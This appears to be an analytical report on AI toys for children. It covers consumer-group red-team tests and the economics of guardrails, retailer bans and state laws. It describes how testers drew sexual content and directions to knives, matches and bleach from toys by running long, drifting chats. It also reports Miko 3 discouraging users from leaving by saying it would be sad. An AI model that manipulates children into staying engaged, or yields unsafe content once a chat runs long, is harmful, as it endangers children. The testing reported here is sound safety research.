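American consumer groups now buy AI toys from ordinary shops and try to get past their guardrails. The results give some idea of whether cheaper toys have weaker guardrails, although the groups did not design their tests to answer that question.

### How the groups test

PIRG bought four toys in 2025, priced from $97 to $199. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) asked the toys where to find knives, guns, matches, pills and plastic bags, and then raised sex, drugs and violence. They asked some questions early in a chat and others in chats of ten minutes to an hour. They set the age to five on toys that had an age setting. They also checked how the toys reacted when a user wanted to stop, what data they collected and what parents could control. The $97 Robot MINI couldn't stay online long enough to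 test.

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). These tests show whether a determined adult can get a bad answer from a toy, but not how often a child would hear one.

In Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026), researchers judged 27 percent of the replies from three toys unsuitable for children. These replies involved self-harm, drugs, mature subjects, risky advice and unsafe role-play. The American non-profit, which reviews media and technology for families, tested Miko 3, Bondu and Curio's Grem. Its researchers set up accounts for children aged 6 to 13, asked prepared questions and also played freely with the toys.

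That rate is probably higher than it would be in ordinary play, because the testers asked harder questions than most children would. At 27 percent, a child who heard ten replies would have a 96 percent chance of hearing at least one unsuitable one. In the organisation's poll, only 4 percent of parents whose children use AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, though another third weren't sure, and parents miss a lot when they are out of the room. The 27 percent covers all three toys together, so it doesn't show whether the more expensive ones did better.

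NBC News bought five toys in December 2025, including Miko 3 and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny. Its report *AI kids' toys talk about sex* says that toys also repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. A brand that tested only for sex and violence would have missed this. Another investigation, led by NBC correspondent Savannah Sellers in late 2026, found severe failures of basic content moderation in toys sold as storytellers and educational companions, according to toynews-online.biz's *Amazon Pulls AI-Powered Toys From Digital Shelves* (2026).

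### Price and results

The table shows PIRG's results for the toys with a known price, plus the Alilo bunny. Dashes mark missing details or a year without a test.

| Toy | Price | Monthly fee | Model | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot MINI | $97 | — | ChatGPT, according to the company | Couldn't stay online | — |
| Curio Grok | $99 | Planned in 2025 | Unclear; Curio shares data with OpenAI and Perplexity | Refused most questions | Listened whenever it was on |
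| FoloToy Kumma | $99 | $4.90 | GPT-4o by default in 2025 | Sexually explicit in long chats | Cut off unsuitable talk |
| GoLabs AI Panda | $120 | — | — | — | Sexually explicit; explained where to find knives |
| Miko 3 | $199 | $14.99, for extras | Unclear; possibly GPT and Gemini | Refused most questions | Protested less when users left |
| Alilo Smart AI Bunny | — | $4.99 | — | Sexually explicit | Sexually explicit; explained where to find knives and bleach |

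Price was a poor guide to how well a toy's guardrails held. In 2025, FoloToy's Kumma and Curio's Grok (which has no connection to the AI model of that name) both cost $99, and both companies appeared to use OpenAI's technology. Grok would talk about dying gloriously in battle in Norse mythology, but it refused, even in a long chat, when a tester asked to carry weapons in the game. Kumma discussed sex in detail. The difference probably came from the companies' own choices. Curio told parents in its app that its toys don't discuss adult themes or violence, while FoloToy did not claim on its website to have robust guardrails.

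In 2026, the $120 panda failed where the $99 bear did well. Miko 3, the most expensive toy in the table, did fairly well in both years. That would fit a weak link between price and safety, but it is only one toy.

Tests of so few toys can't show whether guardrails hold better at higher prices. Two of the seven toys in the 2026 test gave sexually explicit answers. Even if those two had been the cheapest, there would be a 1 in 21 probability of that happening by chance, since there are 21 ways to pick two toys out of seven. If the true failure rates were 30 percent for cheap toys and 10 percent for expensive ones, a tester would need about 60 toys in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But child-safety groups counted just over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site in November 2026.

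The tests are also weak evidence about thin margins, because the toys with known prices all cost $97 or more. If a brand can keep $28 on a 399-yuan toy (about $56), it can probably keep more on a $99 one, even after paying for shipping and a foreign model. All these brands could therefore afford a filter. Their failures show that a comfortable margin doesn't guarantee good guardrails, but they don't show how well guardrails hold on a toy whose seller keeps 64 cents. Toys on Amazon cost from $29 to $499 and the cheapest ones in Shenzhen cost under $14, so a test of thin margins would have to start with toys at the low end of that range.

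The ranking also depends on what testers measure. Kumma had the worst conversations in 2025 but the safest microphone, because it recorded only while someone held a button in its paw. Curio's Grok recorded everything near it whenever it was on, and once interrupted the testers' conversation to comment on another toy. In 2026, a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo unexpectedly photographed a researcher, even in a mode meant to prevent this. Carley (2026), in *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales*, reports that a toy yeti from Ebloma directed users to batteries and plastic bags.

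### Why guardrails weaken in long chats

Kumma would have looked much safer in a short test. When testers asked it early in a chat what cocaine was, it called cocaine a harmful drug and suggested talking about something fun. It gave its most explicit answers in conversations that lasted up to an hour. The GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny also became less reliable as their chats went on.

Murray and colleagues quote a statement from August 2025 in which OpenAI admitted that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade in long ones. A language model writes each reply as a continuation of the text it is given, which includes the brand's instructions and the earlier conversation. If the instructions take up 500 tokens and each exchange takes up 100, the instructions make up 83 percent of the text after one exchange and less than 3 percent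 after an hour at three exchanges a minute.

Late in a long chat, most of the text the model is continuing is the chat itself, although models don't weigh text simply by its length. If the model's last answer was slightly unsuitable, the next question has to go only a little further to get a worse one. One of PIRG's testers talked to Kumma about a children's cartoon and harmless date ideas before bringing up sex. Kumma then added sexual ideas that the tester hadn't mentioned and asked about the user's preferences.

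Long chats also make testing more expensive. If a toy fails in one hour-long chat out of ten, a tester who holds five such chats has a 59 percent chance of seeing no failures. The tester would need 29 chats for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. At $125 an hour, that costs $3,625 for one type of failure in one version of the toy. Automated chats would cost far less, though an AI model may not talk like a five-year-old.

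A separate filter is less vulnerable to this problem. If it reads only the latest reply, earlier messages can't weaken it, and an explicit reply is usually recognisable without context. OpenAI's free filter detects sexual content well, so it would probably have caught much of what Kumma and the bunny said. It has no category for telling a small child where to find knives, so a brand would need another filter for that.

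In 2025, Miko 3's short memory limited how far a conversation could drift. When a tester told it that his favourite colour was blue and then asked what his favourite colour was, it couldn't answer. A separate chat mode let it remember a few exchanges at a time. A short memory also saves the cost of rereading the chat at every turn. But it makes the toy duller, so a brand may lose more from returns than it saves on tokens.

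A brand that wants to keep the memory can repeat its most important rules with each new question. If the reminder takes 200 tokens, repeating it over the 5,400 exchanges of two months' regular play costs about 0.3 yuan (5 cents) at Baidu's prices. This may help, but the brand would need to run long test chats to find out how much.

### Kumma's failure and repair

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. Besides having sexual conversations with testers, Kumma had told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When the testers switched it from OpenAI's GPT-4o to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained in particular detail how to light a match. FoloToy let any owner make that switch on a website, so more versions needed testing.

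The next day, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling Kumma. The Daily Signal's *‘Trouble in Toyland’ Sounds Alarm on AI Toys* (2025) reports that one AI toymaker, evidently FoloToy, halted sales of all its products for a safety audit. The National (2025) adds that FoloToy changed the toy after the audit. By December Kumma was on sale again, and PIRG found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed the sexual subjects from the first test.

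FoloToy could have achieved that result just by blocking the specific questions that had caused trouble in PIRG's report. The 2026 test is better evidence, because Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even when they were long. Daily Voice gives Kumma's price as $99, the same as in 2025.

The simplest explanation is that FoloToy could have afforded better guardrails from the start and added them once its business was at risk. Within days it faced bad publicity, the loss of its main model supplier and a halt in sales shortly before Christmas. The price stayed the same, which suggests that the repair cost little per bear or that the margin was large enough to absorb it.

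However, some of the improvement may have come from a different model. GPT-4o was already old by late 2025, and a newer model may handle long chats better at no extra cost to the toymaker. It isn't clear which model Kumma used in 2026, since FoloToy had advertised an OpenAI model while OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still blocked.

The cost of the repair is also unknown, but the prices of safety work give a rough range. If two employees spent two weeks rewriting the instructions, adding a free filter and testing the result, the work would cost $3,200 at $20 an hour. Spread over 10,000 bears, that is 32 cents each, or 0.3 percent of the price, compared with 6 percent for a round of outside red-teaming.

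The halt in sales may have cost more than the repair. If FoloToy normally sold 1,000 bears in the weeks before Christmas and kept $50 on each, it would have lost $50,000 by selling none. Both figures are guesses, but if they are roughly right, FoloToy could have expected to save money by spending $3,200 on safety before the launch, as long as it thought someone would find the problem.

### Alilo's second failure

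Alilo sells its plastic bunny for children as young as three. In 2025, PIRG found that the bunny gave sexually explicit answers, and Alilo told NBC News that December that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". When PIRG retested the bunny in 2026, it again gave explicit answers. It also explained where to find knives, bleach, batteries and plastic bags, and offered to help look for the bags. PIRG concluded that whatever fix Alilo had put in place was insufficient.

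A shortage of money is an unlikely explanation. The bunny's chatbot costs $4.99 a month, so a family pays $9.98 for two months. Even Amazon's filter with forbidden topics would cost only about a third of that for 30 hours of talk.

Bad publicity was evidently not enough to make Alilo fix its toy bunny properly. The company was still selling the bunny a year after PIRG exposed it. FoloToy faced similar publicity but also lost access to OpenAI's models, which may be why it repaired its toy and Alilo didn't. Other differences between the companies could also explain this, such as FoloToy having better engineers or a problem that was easier to fix.

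Alilo may also have tried to repair the bunny's guardrails and failed. According to PIRG, the guardrails broke down and the bunny "eventually" gave explicit answers, which suggests that they held for a while. If Alilo checked the repair only with short chats, it could have believed that the repair worked. In that case, Alilo lacked a proper test more than money or a motive, and 29 hours of long conversations might have revealed the problem.

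Parents learn very little from a company's promise to review a toy. Alilo and FoloToy both announced reviews in late 2025, but until someone tested the toys again, nobody outside the companies could tell which repair would last.

### What Miko claims and what testers found

The maker of Miko 3 advertises safety more openly than most. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes Miko's statement that its robot beats leading general-purpose AI models in the company's own child-safety tests. Miko also says that PIRG's 2026 report named it the platform with the most consistent guardrails, and that it holds kidSAFE+ COPPA certification.

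The first claim may be true, but general-purpose chatbots are mostly not meant for young children, so a robot built for children aged 5 to 10 ought to do better. People outside the company also can't easily check an internal test. The certificate refers to COPPA, the American law on children's online privacy, so it is little evidence of whether the robot gives suitable answers.

PIRG's results partly support Miko's claim about its guardrails. In 2025 the robot usually told testers to ask a grown-up, but with the age set to five, it also said where to find matches and plastic bags. It sometimes misheard "Hey Miko" as the name of a violent video game for older players and started talking about the game. Common Sense Media was harsher a few months later, rating the risk from AI toys as unacceptable. Miko 3 was one of the three toys behind its 27 percent figure. The two groups used different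 standards, because Common Sense Media also objects to toys that encourage emotional attachment, however polite their answers are.

In 2025, the Miko robot discouraged testers from leaving. When one asked how it would feel if they left, it answered that it would be very sad. When another said they wanted to play with friends, it started a music video. It also gave daily rewards for coming back and suggested content that only paying subscribers could open. Removing these features would add almost nothing to running costs, but it might reduce how long children play and how many parents subscribe. By 2026, the robot was less likely to object when testers ended a conversation, and parents could switch off the chatbot.

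Some of Miko's safety features cost extra. In 2025 the company advertised screen-time limits as part of a subscription that cost $14.99 a month or $99 a year. Murray and colleagues bought the subscription and set a 30-minute limit, but the robot kept going because the limit applied only to part of the phone app. The app also showed 19 minutes of use in a week when they had used the robot for over an hour. Charging for safety features can help a brand pay for them, but children whose parents don't pay go without them.

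The company's size may explain Miko's better answers just as well as the robot's price does. Miko claims to have sold more than 700,000 units, according to *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys*. A $60,000 round of red-teaming that covered them all would cost less than 9 cents per robot. Tiny companies like FoloToy and Curio probably sell far fewer toys, so the same round would cost them more per toy.

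Some very cheap protections were missing at every price. None of the toys that PIRG tested in 2025 automatically alerted parents when a worrying subject came up. Curio gave parents full transcripts that they had to read through themselves, Miko gave only summaries of use, and FoloToy gave nothing. A cheap language model could have checked the chats overnight and picked out the worrying ones for about 4 cents a year, even on a $199 robot.

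## What retailers and governments require, and what it costs

A toy brand that voluntarily pays for safety has to compete with rivals that don't. If a rule makes every seller pay for it, none can undercut the others by skipping the cost, and prices can rise to cover it. In late 2026, Amazon introduced such a rule for AI toys, while eBay and two US states banned AI toys for children.

### Evaders and small makers

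If every seller of a 99-yuan toy has to add a 2-yuan children's filter, the price rises to about 101 yuan and each seller still keeps about 4.5 yuan. A seller who secretly leaves out the filter can charge the same 101 yuan and keep 6.5 yuan, 44 percent more than its honest rivals. Evaders gain more under stricter rules. If the rule also required a year of human review at 13 yuan, a seller who skipped the review would keep 17.5 yuan per toy.

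When a company evades the requirements, removing its toy from sale doesn't help much if the toy soon returns. Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026) relays a *Guardian* report that Amazon removed a plush bunny after a British campaign group tested it. The group found the bunny on sale again 48 hours later under a different seller's name, and Amazon then removed that listing too.

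Suppose a marketplace catches the seller whose toy has no filter once a month, and the toy is back on sale two days later. The seller loses 7 percent of its sales but still earns more than an honest rival. The rival comes out ahead only if the toy is off sale for more than nine days in every thirty. This calculation favors the evader because it assumes that reopening costs nothing and that sales recover at once, even though a new listing has no reviews.

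Fixed testing costs are harder for small makers to recover. If a rule requires a $60,000 round of red-teaming, a brand that sells 300,000 toys has to recover 20 cents on each, while a brand that sells 5,000 has to recover $12. The two compete for the same buyers, so if large brands set the price, the small brand can raise its own by only about 20 cents. The rule can therefore put small brands out of business even if they were willing to comply, while leaving large brands' profits unchanged.

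### Amazon's approval rule

Amazon announced on 2 December 2026 that brands need its approval before they can list an AI toy. According to TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026), an approved toy must comply with privacy and design laws and have content filtering, parental controls and a way for parents to review and delete their child's data. Amazon lets sellers list most products without prior approval, except for goods such as fire extinguishers, car tyres and life jackets, where a defect could hurt someone.

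Approval before listing is harder to evade than removal afterwards, because the seller earns nothing until the toy is approved. The required features are fairly cheap. A filter can cost from nothing to a few yuan per toy, and engineers write the software for parental controls and data deletion only once. If that software costs $20,000, it adds $2 to the cost of each toy for a brand that sells 10,000 and 20 cents for one that sells 100,000.

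A toy can have every feature that TechSpot lists as required and still give bad answers. Alilo's plastic bunny had guardrails of some kind, but they broke down in long conversations. So the rule's effect depends on whether Amazon checks how well a filter works or only that the toy has one. TechSpot reports that Amazon may ask sellers of its other screened products to carry extra liability insurance, pay for an outside test or test the goods continually. Continual testing would suit AI toys best, since a brand can change the model on its server after approval.

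Giella cites a list from the campaign group Fairplay of eight brands whose toys Amazon removed: Miko, Curio, Ebloma, Ropet, GoLabs, Alilo, Contixo and Fitkol. In *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026), Tangermann puts the total in the dozens. AI companions for adults stayed on sale. The removal may be temporary. WSB-TV's *Amazon removes AI toys for safety concerns after Channel 2 investigation* (2026) says it will last until the toys "can prove they are safe", but the Amazon statement it quotes mentions only approval and extra requirements.

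Some sellers got around the rule almost immediately. The Atlanta station saw new listings appear as Amazon removed others, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026). Some of these toys seemed to be for children, but sellers had listed them in categories for adults, where they might avoid the extra checks. Amazon said it was still removing toys that lacked approval.

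It is hard to write a rule that closes this gap. Some adults do buy talking plush toys, including the woman in her early twenties who talks to her Fuzozo for hours a day. Amazon could judge a toy by its pictures and description instead of the category the seller picks, but someone would have to look at each listing.

### What happens to the reward for good guardrails

Amazon removed Miko's robot, even though Miko says the consumer group PIRG found the robot's guardrails the most consistent. Amazon also removed the Alilo bunny, which failed PIRG's tests two years in a row. If retailers remove good and bad toys together, a brand has less reason to pay for good guardrails.

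The earlier condition for when a seller should keep paying for safety can include this risk. As before, *m* is the margin after paying for safety, *s* is the saving from cutting it, *r* is the discount rate and *q* is the yearly chance that a careless seller gets caught and loses the business. Let *b* be the yearly chance that retailers remove every AI toy, whatever its quality. The business is then worth this much per toy of yearly sales:

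with safety: m ÷ (r + b)

without safety: (m + s) ÷ (r + b + q)

The seller does better to keep safety if:

m ≥ (r + b) × s ÷ q

The risk of a blanket removal therefore works like a higher discount rate, because it makes every seller's future sales less certain and so less worth protecting. With a discount rate of 0.5 and no blanket removals, the seller of a 99-yuan toy had reason to pay for a 2-yuan filter if the chance of getting caught was at least 40 percent. If there is also a 50 percent chance each year of a blanket removal, that minimum doubles to 80 percent. For the 399-yuan toy, it doubles only from 0.5 to 1 percent. Brands with comfortable margins, which probably include Miko, should still find a filter worth buying.

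The approval process could more than make up for this if careful brands can resume selling first. Suppose a brand sells 10,000 toys a year, keeps $28 on each and makes half its sales on Amazon. Approval would be worth $140,000 a year, so a $60,000 round of red-teaming would pay for itself in about five months. It might pay off sooner, because fewer competing toys would be on sale.

Fairplay has called on Amazon to explain how it approves toys and to involve experts in writing the guidelines, according to Verghese (2026), in *Breaking News*. If Amazon keeps its criteria secret, a small brand would have to spend the $60,000 without knowing whether it was buying the right test.

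Fairplay doesn't want retailers to sell AI toys, even ones with better guardrails. Its programme director, Rachel Franz, says AI toys have no place in children's lives. Anyone who agrees would see no reason to keep Miko's robot on sale just because it behaves better than Alilo's bunny, even if removing both means toy makers lose an incentive to spend on safety.

### Walmart and eBay

Walmart told Giella that it has controls to block AI-powered or internet-connected children's toys that don't meet its certification requirements, and that it may suspend sellers who break its rules. But TechSpot reports that Walmart, Amazon, Target and Macy's all pulled the Contixo Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, from their online shops after it described historical atrocities in graphic detail to NBC News. The cat had either passed Walmart's certification or been listed without it.

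eBay went further than Amazon. On 4 December it banned toys "designed or advertised for children" that connect to a companion chatbot, as Faisal (2026), in *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*, reports. The ban applies worldwide, while Amazon's removal covers only the United States and Canada.

Cost probably doesn't explain why eBay bans the toys instead of checking them. Checking the 50 or so AI toys that child-safety groups found on Amazon's US site would cost $25,000 if an employee spent ten hours on each at $50 an hour. A ban spares eBay from vouching for a toy that later says something terrible. It also covers toys marketed to children in any category, so a seller can't avoid it by listing a child's toy as one for adults without also changing the description.

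Shoppers in other countries depend on their own governments or on another retailer to act. *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026) reported in November that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

### The bans in California and New York

California's governor signed a four-year ban in September 2026, and New York's governor signed a five-year one on 24 November. Giella gives the main terms:

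| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Toys for | Children under 16 | Children aged 12 and under |
| Starts | 1 January 2027 | 22 February 2027 |
| Length | Four years | Five years |

A toy for 14-year-olds will thus be legal in New York but not in California. Pennsylvania legislators have proposed a three-year ban.

The California law, Senate Bill 867, forbids anyone to make, sell or offer to a retailer a toy that includes a companion chatbot. According to GovBuddy's *SB 867*, the law expires on 1 January 2031. CalMatters (2026) summarises the law's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like, adaptive answers and can sustain a relationship across multiple conversations. A brand might argue that a toy which forgets everything when switched off falls outside that definition, but a court would have to decide. Such a toy would also use fewer tokens.

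Anyone who violates SB 867 faces the same civil liability as companies that break California's rules on companion chatbots, according to LegiList's *SB 867* (2026). Under those rules, someone who suffers harm can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is larger. A single $1,000 award would equal the margin on about 1,560 of the 99-yuan toys. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026) warned that such lawsuits could put significant cost pressure on the courts, but gave no amount.

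The law will probably work mostly through retailers, which have assets and a reputation to lose, because an overseas seller with few assets has little to fear from a California court. Amazon has said it won't sell these toys in California once the ban begins, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

California and New York have about 17 percent of the US population. Without those two states, a brand that sells 10,000 toys spread evenly across the population would lose about 1,700 sales, and the cost of a $60,000 test would rise from $6 to $7.20 per toy sold. A brand that also loses Amazon could lose most of its American business.

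Neither ban takes toys away from families who already have them. Somebody still has to run the filters and correct the model for those toys, but the brand can't make new sales in the state to pay for it. As Klein and Leffler argue about the last season, a seller who knows when sales will end has less reason to protect its name. Most brands also sell elsewhere, which gives them a reason to keep supporting the toys. A small brand that depends on American buyers may switch off its server.

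### A pause or a standard

Supporters of the bans argue that nobody yet knows what a safe AI toy is. The Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the California bill, says a pause would give the state time to build a regulatory framework. Children Now (2026), a group that backed the bill, says a single flaw in a toy's technology could affect millions of children at once and that updates can change how a toy behaves after a parent has bought it. Both points are true of any toy that relies on a cloud model, although the brand can also correct every such toy at once.

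The coalition that wrote to Amazon and eBay asked for companies to prove that toys are safe before they go on sale, instead of leaving shops to remove them "one at a time after harm is found", as Bot Mutiny quotes the letter. The relisted bunny supports this argument. A ban is also the cheapest rule to enforce, because an inspector only has to check whether a toy contains a chatbot, not how it behaves after an hour of conversation.

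The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues against a ban in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots*. It says the bill's definition of a toy could cover tutoring tools and other educational products that involve play. The draft it discussed applied to children under 18. The final law stops at 16, but still reaches further than the main American toy safety standard, which covers toys for children under 14.

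Reason's stronger point is that a ban postpones the problem, because legislators will still have to decide what to require when it ends in 2031. If the price of computing for simple chat keeps falling 4.7-fold a year, running a filter will by then cost about one five-hundredth of what it costs now. Labor costs won't fall like that, so testing and human review will make up nearly all of the safety overhead.

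A standard can make testing much cheaper. Amazon already requires outside checks on ordinary toys, and one shipping company says the laboratory fee is around €100 per product. Laboratories can charge so little because the European toy standards list what to pull, burn or measure. No such list exists for conversations, so everyone who tests an AI toy has to write their own.

If a standard included 3,000 questions from children of different ages, one person could read a toy's replies in about 50 hours. At $20 an hour, that would cost $1,000, or 10 cents a toy for a brand that sells 10,000. Even repeating the test every month, to catch changes to the model, would cost $12,000 a year, or $1.20 a toy for this brand and 12 cents for one that sells 100,000. The laboratory would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, or brands would block just those questions. The test would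 also need some long chats, because guardrails tend to fail in them.

A pause and a standard can work together if somebody writes the standard during the pause. Otherwise, the sellers of the cheapest toys will return in 2031 with the same small margins, and parents still won't be able to tell a good filter from a bad one.

### Security rules in Britain, Europe and the United States

Governments began to regulate the security of connected devices before they considered what the devices say. Britain's rules took effect on 29 April 2024 and cover most consumer devices that connect to the internet, including toys. They have three main requirements:

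- A device can't have a password that is the same on every unit or easy to guess.
- The maker has to publish a way for people to report security flaws.
- The maker has to state how long it will provide security updates.

The first requirement would have stopped Mirai's password list from working, and it costs a few cents per device at most. The third doesn't set a minimum support period, so a maker can comply by promising one month of updates. Buyers can compare the support periods that makers promise, but the requirement helps only if they do. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger, so even a large company has reason to comply.

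The EU's much stricter Cyber Resilience Act became law in December 2024. Makers have to report actively exploited flaws from 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to assess a device's risks, ship it with secure settings and fix flaws for at least five years, unless the device is expected to be in use for less time. Internet-connected toys that talk or film are listed as important products, which face a stricter assessment.

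A maker that sells 100,000 of the $30 cameras would lose more than half its margin if it alone extended support from two years to five. When every rival in the EU has to do the same, the price can rise by a dollar or two. But a maker that sells 10,000 cameras would need $30 per camera for support, which is the camera's whole price. It could survive only by sharing software and patches with other brands.

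The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation applies from 1 August 2030. It requires makers to consider, where relevant, the risks digital toys pose to children's mental health, so it comes closer to regulating what a toy says. It also requires a digital product passport, a record that customs officers and shoppers can open by scanning a code. The passport could make it harder to sell a toy under another name after it has been removed from sale.

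The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label that the Federal Communications Commission designed for connected devices that meet security criteria. It includes a code that links to details such as the support period. UL Solutions, the company picked to run the programme, withdrew in December 2025, before the programme had started. A label like this can help careful makers charge more, but it doesn't stop anyone from selling an insecure device.

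None of these security rules includes a test of whether a toy's answers are suitable for a five-year-old, so a toy could have a unique password and timely updates and still explain how to light a match.

### China's rules on AI companions

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate people and form emotional ties with users. The rules would cover many talking toys. The draft required services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and to get a guardian's consent before a child could use an AI for emotional companionship. It also required a person to take over the conversation if a user clearly said they intended to kill or harm themselves.

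The break reminder needs only a timer, but the human takeover is expensive for a small brand. As with urgent human review, someone has to be on duty at all hours, which costs $8.76 per toy per year for a brand with 10,000 toys in use and 29 cents for one with 300,000. To cover $8.76, the seller of a 99-yuan toy would have to raise its price by more than 60 percent. If a model supplier such as Baidu ran one service for all its customers, the annual cost could fall to a few cents per toy.

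### What compliance costs per device

When it proposed the Cyber Resilience Act in 2022, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost up to €29 billion in a market with a turnover of €1,485 billion. That is about 2 percent of revenue, or roughly 60 cents on a $30 camera. The Commission expected the law to reduce the cost of security incidents by €180 billion to €290 billion a year. The compliance estimate covers software and expensive equipment as well as cheap devices, so the share for any one maker may be far from 2 percent.

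An average also doesn't show the difference between large and small makers. Suppose a maker that sells 100,000 of these cameras pays exactly 2 percent of its revenue, or $60,000. Much of this goes on documents, assessments and engineering that cost the same however many cameras it sells. If the whole $60,000 is fixed in this way, a maker that sells only 10,000 cameras pays $6 per camera, twice its $3 margin.

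Amazon's checks on ordinary toys show more directly what a retailer's rule costs. Staff on the Amazon Seller Forums told sellers in the EU and Britain that from 9 September 2025 the company would require independent verification instead of sellers' own uploaded documents. Amazon gave similar instructions for children's toys in its US and Canadian stores. The checks must be repeated every year, according to the testing company STC's *Amazon Children’s Toys A Comprehensive Guide to "Direct Validation"*.

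Estimates of the fee differ widely. Topway Shipping's *Amazon's New Toy Compliance Policy* gives €80 to €120 per product. A seller in Amazon Seller Forums' *Children's Toys* says it is 300 to 500 or more, without naming a currency. Both figures are informal, and neither covers testing what a toy says.

| Requirement | Total cost | Per device, 10,000 sold | Per device, 100,000 sold |
|---|---|---|---|
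| Ordinary toy test, Topway's figure | About €100 a year | €0.01 | €0.001 |
| Ordinary toy test, the seller's figure | About 400 a year | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Standard test of 3,000 replies | $1,000 | $0.10 | $0.01 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, if all costs are fixed | $60,000 | $6.00 | $0.60 |
| One round of outside red-teaming | $60,000 | $6.00 | $0.60 |

Even cheap tests are a burden for a shop that sells many different toys but only a few of each. One seller on the forum had more than 400 products that all needed checking, which would cost €32,000 to €48,000 at Topway's prices and 120,000 to 200,000 at the other seller's. Paying per product favours brands that sell many copies of one toy. That may not be bad for AI toys, since a shop with 400 of them could hardly know how each one behaves.

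### Whether rules have changed the products

So far, the retailers' rules have mainly changed which toys people can buy. Despite bad publicity, the Alilo bunny stayed on sale for a year after PIRG first exposed it. Walmart, Macy's and Amazon then all dropped it within about two weeks. TechSpot also reports that Smile, whose toy kept switching from English to Mandarin in NBC's tests, voluntarily withdrew some of its toys.

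There is still no evidence that rules have made toys behave better. The clearest improvements, in FoloToy's Kumma and the Miko 3, came before Amazon's rule. Kumma improved after OpenAI, a supplier rather than a regulator or retailer, cut off FoloToy's access.

The Dutch agreement on security updates shows how rules can fail when nobody enforces them. Three years after sellers agreed to state how long devices would get updates, Vetrivel and colleagues found hardly any listings with complete information. Printing a date costs almost nothing, so thin margins can't explain the missing information.

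Amazon is well placed to check whether its rule works. It could buy each approved toy under an ordinary customer's name, repeat the long conversations held with it before approval, and do so again a few months later. If Amazon published the results, parents could see which guardrails still worked.
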